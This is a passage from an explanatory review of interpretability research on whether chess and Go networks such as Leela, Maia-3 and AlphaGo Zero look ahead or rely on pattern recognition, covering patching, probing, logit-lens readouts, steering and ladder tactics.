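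The paper concludes from the low overlap between candidate moves' feature sets that the network reasons about the moves in parallel. But the measure itself produces some of this low overlap, because probabilities add up to 1. When one or two moves hold nearly all the probability, removing a feature that supports one of them usually raises the probability of the other. If the ranking keeps only features that support a move, as the low overlaps suggest, the same feature can seldom appear in both moves' sets. This could also explain why the overlap is lowest when the network is confident.

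Another of the paper's measures avoids most of this problem because it uses changes in the features themselves. In confident positions, removing an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but changed those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. The pathways do seem largely separate. Leela's design would encourage this separation, since the network scores each move from that move's source and target squares. Moves by the same piece share a source square, and their overlap was higher, at 13.7%.

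Separate pathways are compatible with search, because a simple chess program also evaluates each candidate move separately and compares the results at the end. They are equally compatible with heuristics that score each move independently, and most of the named features in the Qxh7 example describe the current position. To be evidence of search, the pathways for several moves in the same position would each have to contain future moves and some measure of how good the result is, and the overlap figures don't show whether they do.

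The value network's estimates are another reason to doubt that Leela compares lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that, in puzzles Leela solves, the average estimated winning chance is 63.0% before the winning move and 88.6% after it. If the network had already found the best line and adopted its value, the two figures should be close. The policy network may still compare lines in a way that the value estimate doesn't reflect.

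A more direct test would use positions where the opponent has two plausible replies and only one refutes the first move. If damaging the network's information about the refuting reply raised the first move's score before the softmax, the network would probably be taking the strongest reply into account. Cruz's positions, like the original puzzles, can't be used for this test because they have only one likely reply to each first move.

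### How far the evidence reaches

The systematic evidence on how many moves ahead networks look comes from one network, T82. It is strong for the 3rd move in sacrifices, moderate and uneven for the 5th, and weak for the 7th. The evidence on whether a network compares two lines of play also comes from T82, and covers only short tactical positions in which the network is already uncertain.

The evidence from a second network, BT4, comes only from individual examples. One is the same knight sacrifice on g6. In the pathway for that move, a group of features represents the rook's attack from h4, and a feature in the last layer passes this information back to g6. Other features represent the h7 pawn's defence of g6, which makes Black's capture possible. This is consistent with the findings on T82 and fills in more of the steps, but one position can't show how often BT4 looks ahead.

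The two networks are also closely related, with the same number of layers and the same kind of attention bias. In Maia-3, the network trained on human games, Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins, many of them most active on the squares involved. A network can recognize forks and pins in the current position, so these features aren't evidence that a third network looks ahead.

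## Is this look-ahead or recognition of multi-move patterns?

The experiments show that Leela's choice of move depends on information about the squares of later moves. In the comments on Jenner and colleagues' post about their work, the LessWrong user p.b. objected that this doesn't amount to look-ahead, because a network that had learned whole combinations as multi-move patterns would need the same information.

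p.b. describes how a network might learn the knight sacrifice on g6. It starts by learning that the knight move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The move fails in some positions with these features, and the network learns the exceptions from examples. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. A black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to land. After enough examples, the network plays the sacrifice when it works and avoids it when it doesn't.

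Patching h4 in such a network would lower the knight move's score, as it does in Leela, because the pattern depends on whether the rook can safely land there. A probe could probably find h4 too, since that square is part of the pattern. p.b. therefore argues that these methods can't separate the two accounts even in principle. Both accounts require the network to contain the information and differ only in how the network arrived at it.

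According to p.b., the two differ in how well they generalize. Look-ahead is a general procedure that predicts a move, works out the resulting position and assesses it, so it can find combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose no training position had featured a piece dropping back to block a mate. A pattern-based network might still compute that the bishop on d2 can reach h6, because that is useful for many purposes. But nothing in its training would have connected that fact to the knight sacrifice, so it would still recommend the sacrifice. A network that worked through the moves would find the block.

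This standard is stricter than the one Jenner and colleagues set. They claimed only that Leela represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the present one. A pattern that explicitly represented the rook's move to h4 would arguably meet their standard. The dispute is therefore partly about how general a mechanism must be to count as look-ahead, but there is also a factual disagreement about what Leela would do with an unfamiliar combination.

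### A continuum from lookup to search

Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuum. A lookup table with a stored move for every position is at one end, and a pure tree search with no heuristics is at the other. A network could learn the g6 sacrifice only for those exact squares, or it could learn a version that also works in mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it could learn that the h7 pawn doesn't really protect g6, because capturing there would open the h-file. That lesson would also help with captures on g6 by other pieces.

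The blocking bishop can be generalized in the same way. A network that had seen a bishop block a rook's mate from h4 might fail when the rook stands on h3. It might instead handle the whole h-file, rook mates anywhere on the board, or mates by bishops as well. Jenner guessed that Leela lies far from both extremes.

p.b. answered that the argument doesn't need a sharp boundary. It needs only some part of the continuum that is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the patching and probing results. That seems right, so the question is whether Leela lies in that part.

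Jenner's main evidence that Leela isn't just recognizing multi-move patterns is that it uses the same components in many different positions. If each combination had its own mechanism, a single attention head, L12H12, shouldn't matter in so many puzzles, and one small probe shouldn't be able to predict the 3rd move in most of them. Cruz later found that the same head also connects the 5th move to the 3rd, which strengthens this argument.

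But shared components rule out only very narrow patterns. L12H12 carries information between squares, and many separately learned patterns could use the same connection, just as they could use a general circuit for bishop moves. The head also works mainly in sacrifices. A broad pattern such as "give up a piece, then strike on another square" would fit these results about as well as a general procedure.

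There is a small example of how a network can build a pattern from reusable parts in Litman (2026), *fork around and find out part 2*, a forum post about the smallest version of Maia-3. Litman studied knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and applied the network's output stage to each layer's activations to see how the score of the move develops. He compared the score of the full fork, F, with the score when the knight only gives check, C, when it only attacks the queen, Q, and when it does neither, N. If the network stored the fork as a separate pattern, the fork should score more than its parts predict, so that

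I = F − C − Q + N

would be well above zero. In fact, I stayed near zero in most layers and rose to about 1.5 only at the end. The network therefore seems to build most of its preference for the fork by adding up two simpler threats. The final rise isn't negligible, though, since a score difference of 1.5 multiplies a move's odds by about 4.5. A fork is also only one move deep, so the result isn't evidence of look-ahead. It does suggest that "pattern recognition" covers more than stored configurations.

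p.b. also argued that a network on its way from patterns to an algorithm should reach a point where it needs less stored knowledge. Small networks sometimes do this on toy tasks, in what researchers call grokking: after a long period of memorizing examples, they suddenly start to generalize. p.b. doubts that this happens in Leela. Jenner saw no single turning point on his continuum, because any step away from a lookup table already saves some storage. But he too expected most of Leela's parameters to hold knowledge and patterns. Jenner and colleagues had also noted in their paper that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits, which makes a large collection of heuristics plausible from the start.

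### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. looked for evidence in positions unlike those in ordinary games. Chess composers design problems, usually with a first move that is hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and removed those with invented rules or with solutions that failed a Stockfish check. This left 54,424 in which White moves first and wins.

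In many of these problems, White has an overwhelming advantage and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. For this reason, p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten turns.

Leela chose the winning first move in slightly more than half of the problems. p.b. reasoned that if it had done so by calculating, it should have done worse on deeper mates. Its value network should also have given White a high chance of winning whenever its policy network had found the mate, since the two networks share nearly all their layers.

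Neither prediction held. Leela generally solved the deeper mates more often. Its estimate of White's winning chances averaged about 40% in the mates it solved and 30% in those it missed, regardless of depth. The estimate also depended heavily on material, and its average fell to about zero when White was far enough behind, even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

p.b. took this to mean that Leela recognizes several tactical motifs that might combine into something good, without establishing that they do. Although p.b. allowed for an occasional contribution from look-ahead, the post concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success.

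The result on depth is weak evidence for this. p.b.'s own explanation is that composers make the first move of a short problem more surprising because they have fewer moves to work with. If so, depth is a poor measure of how hard the first move is to find, whatever method the solver uses. However, BT4's estimated success rate on the first move did fall with depth in the mates that Miłosz and colleagues gave it.

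Jenner's reply was mainly about the value estimates. He suspected that many of the problems were too hard for Leela, and that it often found the first move because it looked natural, without working out why it wins. If so, a network that looks ahead in easier positions would still give low estimates here. He and his colleagues had tried to exclude such lucky guesses by discarding puzzles whose moves a much weaker network could find. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but expected critics to say it selected positions this kind of network is bad at.

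Jenner concedes a lot to p.b. with this explanation, because it means that heuristics alone can find many first moves that composers meant to be surprising. Jenner also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength.

The averages do leave some room for calculation. Suppose that Leela's estimate is 90% when it has found the win, and 30% when it has only guessed the move, the same as in the problems it missed. If it found the win in a share s of the mates it solved, then

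0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.4

which gives s = 1/6, or about 17%. Both assumed figures are rough. The true share could well be lower, since p.b. saw no big difference between the whole distributions of estimates for solved and unsolved problems.

The test also assumes that the value network reflects what the policy network has found, but the two can disagree. In 97.0% of the puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* where Leela finds the winning move and then discards it, the value network gave a higher winning chance after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. The value network had an easier task because it evaluated positions after the moves had been played, but the result still shows that the policy network can reject a move that the value network rates higher.

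In other positions, the value estimate does seem to depend on specific winning moves. Jenner described an unpublished test to Filan, using a few positions with two ways to begin a mating sequence. Disrupting one of these moves in the network left the value estimate high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. This suggests the value network represented both moves as winning. Jenner and his colleagues tried this only briefly and had no good way to find many suitable positions.

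The composed problems are therefore fairly good evidence that Leela can choose many winning moves without having found the win. They are much weaker evidence about Jenner and colleagues' filtered puzzles, where Leela gave high probability to every later move of the winning line as well as the first. Repeating the patching experiments on the composed problems that Leela solves could connect the two sets of results. If the square of the 3rd move mattered only in problems where Leela's value estimate was high, that would support Jenner and colleagues' explanation.

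### Removing positions from the training data

p.b. noted that a clear answer would require control over the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár had such control in the test of unusual positions mentioned earlier, which they first released in 2025 and published the next year as *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on DeepMind's dataset, to choose Stockfish's best move in a single pass. Before training, they removed certain kinds of positions that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as those where a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start. About 525 million positions remained.

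They then tested the network on familiar and unfamiliar boards, with about 1,000 positions in each set:

| Test set | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of a kind removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Other boards with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
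| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

The network clearly generalized the rules of chess to the unfamiliar puzzles. In the 342 positions with a pinned piece, it tried only four times to move one illegally, which would have exposed its own king. It made no other illegal moves.

Its puzzle solving seems to generalize almost as well. Its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 54.7% on unfamiliar puzzles, a drop that chance could explain. However, those puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which may have made them easier and hidden part of a real decline. The results also don't settle the argument between p.b. and Jenner, because the researchers removed certain kinds of boards from the training data but didn't remove any kinds of combinations, so a network could still rely on stored patterns.

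The other results are less favourable but harder to interpret. A puzzle has one move that is much better than the rest, whereas many other positions have several good moves, so a network can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake. This is especially true of starting positions, where the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.

With the back-rank pieces shuffled, the network played d4 or c4 (advancing the queen's pawn or the pawn next to it two squares) in 72% of positions. Stockfish played one of those moves in 28%, and otherwise chose among many others depending on where the pieces stood. The network seems to have carried over its opening moves from normal chess.

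On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network apparently played no better than chance. It matched Stockfish 2% of the time, as would a player choosing at random among 50 legal moves. Tree search needs no training examples of such boards, so p.b. would expect this kind of failure from pattern recognition. But a network that looked ahead could also fail this way, because look-ahead is only useful if the network can evaluate the positions it reaches.

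### Playing variants of chess

The researchers also had the network play full games against Stockfish at each of its five lowest skill levels. It scored 61% in normal chess, finishing third of the six players, but only 36% in Fischer random chess (Chess960), where it finished fifth. Stockfish played the opening moves before these games began, so unfamiliar openings don't fully explain the decline.

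Against opponents on Lichess, the network's rating was nearly the same in fast games of normal chess (1550) and in Fischer random (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled start hurts them too, while Stockfish calculates in either game. That may be part of the explanation, but the two ratings also come from different pools of players. Only 14% of the network's normal chess games were against humans, compared with 57% of its Fischer random games.

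Horde chess is a much bigger change, because White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but scored only 15% and finished last. It won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper reports 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results table implies 45, and 76 is the total for both colours. Even 45 wins is surprising for a goal the network had never trained on. It may not have needed to understand the goal, since capturing undefended pieces is a good heuristic in normal chess and almost the whole aim for Black in Horde.

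The first version of the paper concluded that such networks capture more compositional structure than one would expect from statistical pattern matching alone. The published abstract describes the network's rule-following as robust but its strategic reasoning as "more limited", which fits the results better.

These tests are only indirect evidence about Leela. The tested network is much weaker, and nobody has examined its internals for look-ahead, so it may have none to generalize. The tests do show that one chess network can apply the rules on almost any board, while its choice of good moves depends much more on how familiar the position is. Strong Go networks also have blind spots in unusual positions, which a later section covers.

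### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

In the original discussion, p.b. proposed a more direct experiment. Researchers would train a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position leads to forced checkmate, but they would remove one tactical motif from the checkmate examples while keeping it in the move examples. The network would learn which moves to play in that motif without being trained to predict that they lead to mate. If it looked ahead, it could still predict the mate by following the moves to the end. p.b. expected the network to fail almost completely at predicting these mates.

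Jenner expected the network to succeed if the motif was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He also thought success would be more likely if the two predictions shared most of their computation. A single success or failure would therefore not settle the question, and researchers would have to measure how accuracy changes as they withhold broader motifs.

The checkmate predictor could also succeed without looking ahead. Because the move examples still include the missing motif, the shared layers would learn to favour its sacrifices. The predictor could learn from other motifs that a strong preference for giving up a piece with check usually means a forced mate, and apply that shortcut here. Detecting this would require positions where the same sacrifice is the best move but wins only some material. A network that looked ahead should distinguish these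 from real mates.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) found only one earlier study that used chess to compare generalization with memorization in transformers, the one by Mészáros and colleagues.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a language model with only 25 million parameters on 13.3 million positions from Lichess puzzles, which are labelled with 74 themes. On new puzzles with mates in one to three, the model found a correct move in 81.7% of positions. The same model trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games found a correct move in 2.2%, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal.

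Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the puzzle scores of language models trained on chess. That may be true, but the comparison between the two models is weak evidence for it, because the second had about 1/240 as many positions to learn from and hadn't learned the rules. Tang also withheld 1,000 puzzles from every theme rather than a whole theme, so the model had seen many examples of each kind of combination. Researchers could use the same labelled puzzles to withhold a whole theme, but they would also have to find and remove unlabelled examples of it from any ordinary games in the training data.

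p.b.'s other proposal was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king checkmated. A network with a general procedure for following moves could keep it and change only what it looks for. Patterns for forcing mate against a resisting opponent should help much less. p.b. admitted that the result would be hard to interpret, and Jenner's prediction shows why. He expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of things closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela already represents how the pieces move and which squares surround the king, and both are useful in any kind of mate.

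This experiment also seems not to have been done. The Horde games are the closest to it because they also changed the goal, but that network wasn't retrained. A better comparison would be between Leela and a network that has learned the same rules and piece movements but shows no sign of look-ahead. If Leela learned helpmates much faster than that network, what it had learned about the pieces couldn't explain the difference on its own.

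## Does the look-ahead decide which move the network plays?

A network could look ahead, find the winning line and still play something else, because other computations also affect its output. Jenner and colleagues would have missed such cases, since they kept only puzzles that Leela solves. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) also examines Leela's failures. Earlier sections cite the latest, expanded version of this paper, from autumn 2026, under its new title, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

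### Reading out a move after every layer

Sandmann and colleagues mainly used the logit lens, a tool from research on language models. It applies a network's output stage to the activations after an earlier layer, to show what the network would choose if it had no further layers. This is simple in networks where each layer only adds to the vectors, but Leela also rescales them after every addition. To read out a move after layer 8, for example, they ran the network to the end, replaced everything the later layers would have added with zeros, and kept the rescaling. Leela's 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14.

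They then treated each readout as a separate player and held a tournament, with 400 games between each pair:

| Readout after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1030 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The readouts also played other programs on Lichess, where the blitz rating rose from 946 for the readout after layer 11 to 2,099 for the full network.

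The middle layers may contribute more than the plateau suggests, because Leela's output stage reads a move's score only from that move's own squares. The logit lens therefore misses anything stored elsewhere, such as the information stored on the rook's future square in the knight sacrifice. L12H12 moves that information in layer 12, where the steep rise begins. This timing fits look-ahead well, but look-ahead is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the largest gain, almost 600 points, comes from layer 14, where no one has yet identified a look-ahead head.

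Leela's ranking of the moves also changes late. In the first version of the paper, the ranking had little in common with the final one until about layer 12. GPT-2's ranking of possible next tokens approached its final order almost linearly from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues caution that Leela's rescaling might account for part of this difference.

### Forgotten puzzles

Because the ranking changes so late, Leela can rank a puzzle's correct first move top after an earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call such puzzles forgotten. They used filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line after the first move was played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones out of about 900,000 from Lichess.

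In their main example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen:

| Readout after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move already leads after layer 0, far too early for the look-ahead heads to have contributed. At that point the network gives 98% of the probability to four queen captures, so it probably just favours captures in general. Layer 12 is the first to clearly separate the winning capture from the others, as one would expect if look-ahead information arrives there. The last two layers then switch the network's top choice to a different move.

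In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The paper's five other worked examples are all sacrifices.

However, the definition of "forgotten" is broad enough to cover both a well-supported solution that loses out only at the end and a good guess that doesn't last. The right move is still on top after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, so in the rest it lost the top spot earlier. With so many readouts per puzzle, some will rank the right move first by luck. Other cases are near ties, such as a queen sacrifice that gets 36.0% against 36.1% for a pawn move.

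### Is the look-ahead still there?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original experiments on these puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed. Patching the squares of the 1st and later moves still had an unusually large effect on the correct move's log odds. Removing the single L12H12 weight that connects the 3rd move's square to the 1st lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, about as often as Jenner and colleagues had found in solved ones. In 61.6% of cases, removing that weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

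On the forgotten set, probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap seems to come from the puzzles themselves, because probes of a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten set.

These results show that information about the 3rd move is present and affects the score of the 1st, but not that it put the correct move in the lead in the earlier layers. To test that, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move led after layer 13. When they removed the L12H12 weight, the move lost its lead at that layer in 29.9% of the puzzles. When they also removed the corresponding weight in L13H3, which partly backs up L12H12, it lost its lead in 44.4%. When they instead removed each head's most-used other weight, it lost its lead in only 7.5%.

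The difference from the control is large, so look-ahead clearly matters in many of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues reasonably regard 44.4% as a lower bound, because the information may affect the move by other routes. But the right move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles, and heuristics may have been enough in some of those. The paper's conclusion that "the model computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is therefore too strong for the whole set.

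The value network gives another reason for caution. If Leela had computed the win but not played it, we might expect a high estimate of its winning chances. The estimate averages 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. To explain the low figure, Sandmann and colleagues average the value estimates after each legal move, weighted by how likely the policy network is to play it. The result is 23.0%, so the value network's estimate seems to reflect the moves that the policy network prefers.

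But the value network learned from games played with a tree search, which would usually find the winning move here. According to the researchers' test, the search would spend 93.1% of its visits on that move, after which the value network estimates a 75.6% chance of winning. Its estimate at the start of the puzzle should therefore be at least 0.931 × 75.6% ≈ 70%. The actual estimate is 21.6%, almost as bad a miss as the policy network's. A more cautious account is that look-ahead provides some evidence for the winning move, and the later layers give that evidence too little weight.

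### A late preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that the last layers favour safe moves. They measured this with Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation terms, the same ones McGrath and colleagues used as concepts. For a concept c and the move probabilities π read out after a given layer, they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves m. If the network gives 80% to a move that improves the king's safety by 10 centipawns and 20% to one that worsens it by 30, for example, then Δc for king safety is 8 − 6 = 2. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, which create threats or expose the enemy king. The last few layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

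This shows a correlation, so the researchers also tried to weaken the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs. After a chosen layer, they changed every square's vector h to

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here v is a unit vector in the direction that increases the final policy's Δc fastest, averaged over the positions from computer games. The number n is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength.

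The setting that worked best on ordinary puzzles used the concept of opponent threats, after layer 13, with α = −0.5. This makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The change is large because the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector. With this setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting.

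On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random vectors helped much less. Steering let the network solve 519 puzzles it had missed, but made it miss 129 it had solved. The researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other, which guards against picking a setting that worked by luck.

### Does the steering identify the cause?

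With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Given the total of 519, these percentages imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer had solved. Nearly half of the gains therefore came from puzzles where there was no earlier success to restore. In these cases, the vector may have strengthened a weak sign of the right move, or it may just have made the network more likely to play forcing moves, which are usually correct in puzzles.

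Sandmann and colleagues tested this second possibility. Concepts that better distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves tended to work better for steering, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, and opponent threats exceeded the prediction by the most of any concept. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers and worked only slightly better than predicted. A preference for certain types of moves therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

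Steering in layer 2 provides better evidence that the problem lies in the last layers. It raised the solve rate to 92.1%, almost as much as steering in layer 13, though the network now failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the right move's probability changed through the middle layers almost as it does without steering. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. The early change apparently stopped the final layer from suppressing the solution, rather than helping the network find it.

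Even so, a vector can change a network's behaviour without corresponding to a variable the network uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that common steering methods don't address whether the direction they find is uniquely determined. If several directions would have the same effect, the success of the one labelled "opponent threats" is weak evidence that the network suppresses the move because it detects such threats. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements its preference for safety. There is fairly good evidence that Leela's last layers suppress forcing moves too strongly in these puzzles, but weaker evidence that a preference for safety is the reason.

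### Was the training target at fault, and do puzzles exaggerate the problem?

Leela's policy network learned to imitate a tree search. If the search also favored safe moves in these positions, playing them would be correct by the standard of the network's training. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used in training. The resulting target gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1%, and the most visited move was correct in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training objective would therefore have favored the solution, but the network had probably never seen these positions.

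A preference learned elsewhere could still be good on average. In forgotten puzzles, the last layer worsens the training loss from 1.72, measured at the readout after layer 13, to 2.22. In solved puzzles it improves the loss by about the same amount, from 1.03 to 0.52. Some of this contrast is automatic, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. But solved puzzles outnumber forgotten ones by almost three to one even in this selection, and the last layer adds almost 600 rating points in games. Training would therefore tend to preserve what the last layer does, despite the forgotten puzzles.

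Puzzles make the problem look more common than it is in play, because every puzzle has a winning combination. Even so, the roughly 450 forgotten puzzles are only 4.5% of the general set and about two fifths of Leela's failures there, and the rate in ordinary games is probably lower still. The steering results come from puzzles alone, so it's unclear whether the steered network would also play better in ordinary games. BT4 played worse after Miłosz and colleagues trained it only on puzzles.

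In the full engine, the tree search corrects most of these mistakes, which would go uncorrected in a network without one. The engine finds the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it may examine 8 positions, and in 97.8% when it may examine 800. When the policy is read out after layer 13 instead, the engine finds the right move in 75.3% of them with 8 positions, so the last layer means more search is needed to find these solutions.

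The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked, including smaller ones, but they ran the causal experiments only on T82.

### The same weights at a different skill setting

Which parts of a network affect its output can also depend on how someone runs it. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers. Maia-3, the network trained on human games, represents the rating k that it takes as an input as a mixture of two learned vectors:

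e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 lowers γ from 0.86 to 0.50 without changing any of the network's weights.

At each rating, Litman removed every attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If m(ℓ) is the sum of the absolute changes for the heads in layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

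Σ ℓ · m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ)

For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between ratings of 700 and 2500. For similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. An early head, L2H8, contributed about the same amount throughout. Two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, became four to eight times as important for knight forks and ended up accounting for 30% of the total effect.

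Litman compares this with evidence that expert human players plan further ahead. But a network can use later layers without considering later moves, and the results give little sign that Maia-3 looks further ahead. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted towards later layers. On puzzles, the solution shifted further than the best other move by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. Longer look-ahead should have made this difference grow with the length of the mate. For sacrifices, where the evidence of look-ahead in Leela is strongest, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

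The study matters more as a warning about circuits, because a head that seems unimportant at one skill setting can be among the most important at another. A head's role is also easy to misread. In *fork around and find out part 3* (2026), about the smallest Maia-3, Litman retracted an earlier description of one head as a fork detector, because tests on specially constructed positions showed that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. Researchers have tested L12H12 mostly in positions with a winning combination, so its role in ordinary positions could also be different.

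### What this means for the control claim

There is good evidence that look-ahead affects Leela's output, in forgotten puzzles as well as solved ones, but it does not always determine the output. In one position, layer 12 gives 88.3% to the queen capture on f1, which forces mate, yet Leela retreats the queen to c8.

Predicting the move from the circuit requires knowing how strongly everything else affects the choice, including in positions unlike those where researchers found the circuit. Nobody has measured this for Leela in general, and Sandmann and colleagues point to reports of similar late overrides in language models. It is also unsafe to infer the network's internal computation from its moves. Judged by its moves alone, Leela would seem unable to solve the forgotten puzzles, but adding one fixed vector makes it solve most of them.

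## What do Go networks add?

Go has ladders, which are forced sequences of moves so long that the result can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. The chess experiments mostly lack this kind of problem. Human beginners understand ladders after a few examples, but programs that beat the best professionals have had trouble with them.

### One small ladder

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

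On a 7×7 board with columns A to G and rows 1 to 7, White has a stone on C3, and Black has stones on B3, C2 and D2. Black plays C4, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, D3. White extends to D3, and the two stones now have two liberties, D4 and E3. Black fills E3, so White has to extend to D4. The sequence continues: Black D5, White E4, Black F4, White E5, Black E6, White F5, Black G5, White F6, Black F7, White G6. White has reached the edge with one liberty left, G7. Black fills it and captures eight stones.

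Now suppose White had a stone on F6 from the start. When White reaches F5, the running stones connect to it and have three liberties, so Black can't catch them. Black is also left with weak stones all along the chase. For example, White can play F3 to threaten both E3 and F4. The stone on F6 therefore turns Black's first move, C4, from a correct move into a mistake.

Players call such a stone a ladder breaker. A ladder advances one line diagonally every four moves, so on a full-size board it can last about 60 moves, and the breaker can be more than a dozen lines away. The stones around C3 look the same whether or not the breaker is there. In most chess puzzles the sequence of moves is far shorter, so a network can more easily learn the whole combination as a multi-move pattern.

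Ladders still have two drawbacks as a test. Every move is forced, so a network can solve them by looking ahead along one line, without search. A network can also use a shortcut and just check whether White has a stone on the diagonal. The shortcut usually works, but it fails if Black also has a stone on F5. Then White runs out of liberties at E5, before reaching F6, and Black captures five stones. A network that worked through the moves would get this right.

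### Strong programs that misread ladders

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports the surprising finding that the program learned ladders much later in training than other basic tactics. Without tree search, its network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With tree search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

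*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) studied ladders more closely in an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. An early version of the program won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The researchers took the decisive position from each of 100 games with ladders and tracked how often the program made a mistake there during training. Its handling of ladders improved, got worse after the researchers lowered the learning rate, and then recovered, but the program never fully mastered them. Raising the tree search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

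The network's scores determine which lines the tree search explores, so a network that scores a ladder wrongly probably also steers the search away from it. This could explain why 1,600 simulations aren't enough for a single line of 60 moves. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize specific situations instead, but their experiment doesn't test this.

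KataGo is the strongest public Go program. Its network's input includes a map of the stones that a ladder would capture, so its skill at ladders is no evidence of learned look-ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists the addition of this map among the changes that made KataGo faster to train and protected it from some known weaknesses.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

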